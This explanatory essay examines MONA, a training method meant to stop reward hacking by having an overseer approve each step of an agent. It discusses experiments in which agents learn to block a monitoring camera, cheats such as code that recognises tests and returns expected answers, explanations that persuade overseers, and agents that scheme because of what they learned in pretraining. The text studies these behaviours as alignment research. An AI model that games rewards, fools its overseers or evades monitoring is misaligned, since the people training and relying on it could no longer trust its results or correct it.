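| Would this step help if I had to finish the task myself? | The agent can't use any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Would it help the agent finish, as far as I can see? | The overseer may overrate a step |
| What does a better-informed forecaster expect? | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a cheat |
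| What happens if I finish the task in a simulation? | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
| What happens if the agent finishes it in a simulation? | Any cheat that works in the simulation pays |
| What really happened? | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases and used it for their main language-model experiments.

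Commercial pressure favours the methods at the bottom of the table, because human judgement is expensive. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is rarely clear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate its value from the task's final outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that uses only final results to teach a model to check steps. A model trained this way may be very useful for finding mistakes in a proof, but if it supplied the approval in MONA, it could reintroduce the strategies MONA is meant to exclude.

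The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers added random errors to it in the camera game, an agent that looked only one move ahead failed the task more often. It did better if it could also count rewards a few moves into the future, but if it could count too many, it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, some number of moves in between gave good results without cheating. The researchers could find that number because they knew what the cheat was. When they made the camera harder to block, the agent could safely look further ahead, so the safe distance depends on how complicated the cheat is. In real work, nobody would know that.

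Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the results of the camera game using data the original team had released. Agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. MONA agents with perfect forecasts never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with one that a program learned from recorded games. The program estimated the chances of honest play and of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two.

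The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or one that exploits the flaws in the learned forecast.

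### What Move 37 would have cost

The experts who first thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring AlphaGo's moves by how promising they looked would have given Move 37 a low score, and a program trained on those scores would probably never have learned to play it. Grant reviewers put similar pressure on applicants by marking down novel proposals.

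AlphaGo could safely learn from results because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Most work has no such score. When an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that nobody understands, it may have found something good that people had missed, or it may have found a fault in the reward. Suppose a share g of these strategies are truly good and gain G each, while the rest cause a loss L. Learning them is worthwhile only if

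gG > (1 − g)L.

In Go, the share of strategies that are good, g, is close to 1. If the harm from a bad strategy in a hospital is nine times the benefit from a good one, approving strategies does more good than harm on average only if more than 90% of them are good. The manager can't easily estimate g, because she would have to tell good strategies from bad ones.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought the possible harm was still limited and developers could detect and patch most cheating. That judgement looks more doubtful now. Wong and colleagues mention unchecked reward hacking as one suggested explanation for the intrusion at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

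The loss may also be smaller than Move 37 suggests, because recognising a good step is often easier than inventing one. A manager who could not devise the best operating-theatre schedule may still see that swapping two surgeons would free an afternoon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each step, a MONA agent does at least as well as a perfect imitation of that expert. The agent can take a step that the expert would not have thought of but would be glad to continue from. If the approval instead correctly measured how well the best possible agent would do after each step, the MONA agent would act optimally. Both results assume that the approval is exact and the training is flawless.

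The agent can also propose a novel plan and explain it. If AlphaGo had been able to show the commentators the positions its move would lead to, some of them might have approved it. By teaching the overseer something new, the agent could earn approval for good ideas she would never have had. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make reward hacking within a single step more likely, since training will favour persuasive ones. Anthropic found that its classifier caught more when it could not read the agent's explanations. Explanations are more useful when the overseer can check them, such as a forecast of next week's overtime under a schedule she can test herself.

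### Judging one step at a time

Flattery remains possible because MONA doesn't prevent cheats that fit into one step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write code that recognises the ten tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* discusses the worry that an agent seeking approval will use its ingenuity to exploit its users. He doesn't consider this a reason to give up on approval-seeking agents, but says he would be more comfortable with a design that avoided the problem.

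Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are easier to judge than long plans and can usually do less harm. Single steps can still be hard to judge, as most of Anthropic's testers showed when they approved a plainly dangerous command. Someone overseeing an AI's training has an advantage over those testers, because no work has to wait for her decision. Farquhar and colleagues suggest she could spend weeks on one judgement or commission a research project on it.

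The reply also depends on the steps being small. A manager can judge "move this operation to Thursday", but "reorganise the theatres" could contain an entire cheat. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be safely smaller than the smallest step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent, though it might be very small.

Smaller steps need more judgements. If an agent takes 1,000 steps per task and trains on 10,000 tasks, somebody has to make ten million judgements. Byrnes points out that if an agent is to evaluate its plans this way as it thinks, billions or trillions of judgements might be necessary, so a learned model has to replace the person. He sees two problems with this. The model's judgements may come to differ from those of the person it imitates, and they can draw only on what she knows. If an agent inventing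 a new material considers an idea that uses concepts the overseer has never met, a model that imitates her has no basis for judging it. Byrnes has no solution to either problem and doubts that Christiano's own methods would work.

A series of approved steps can also end badly by accident. If the manager prefers the new booking form because it is shorter, the agent will switch to it and may later discover that cancellations no longer count against the agent. MONA removes the reward for setting up this cheat in advance, but the agent can still find it by chance. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a training process that searches for such cheats, because schemes that look good while doing harm are hard to find by luck.

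An agent may also plan ahead for reasons unrelated to this training. Before any reinforcement learning begins, a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many examples of people scheming. Developers also try to give their models a stable character, which might include its own aims. Such an agent could use a single step to commit itself to a longer plan, even though MONA never rewarded it for doing so.

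In the camera game, the researchers used MONA to further train an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it stopped about as quickly as a new agent learned to play honestly. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agent cheated in every game, so the training had constant opportunities to correct it. The training would not correct an agent that cheated only in situations that never came up during training.
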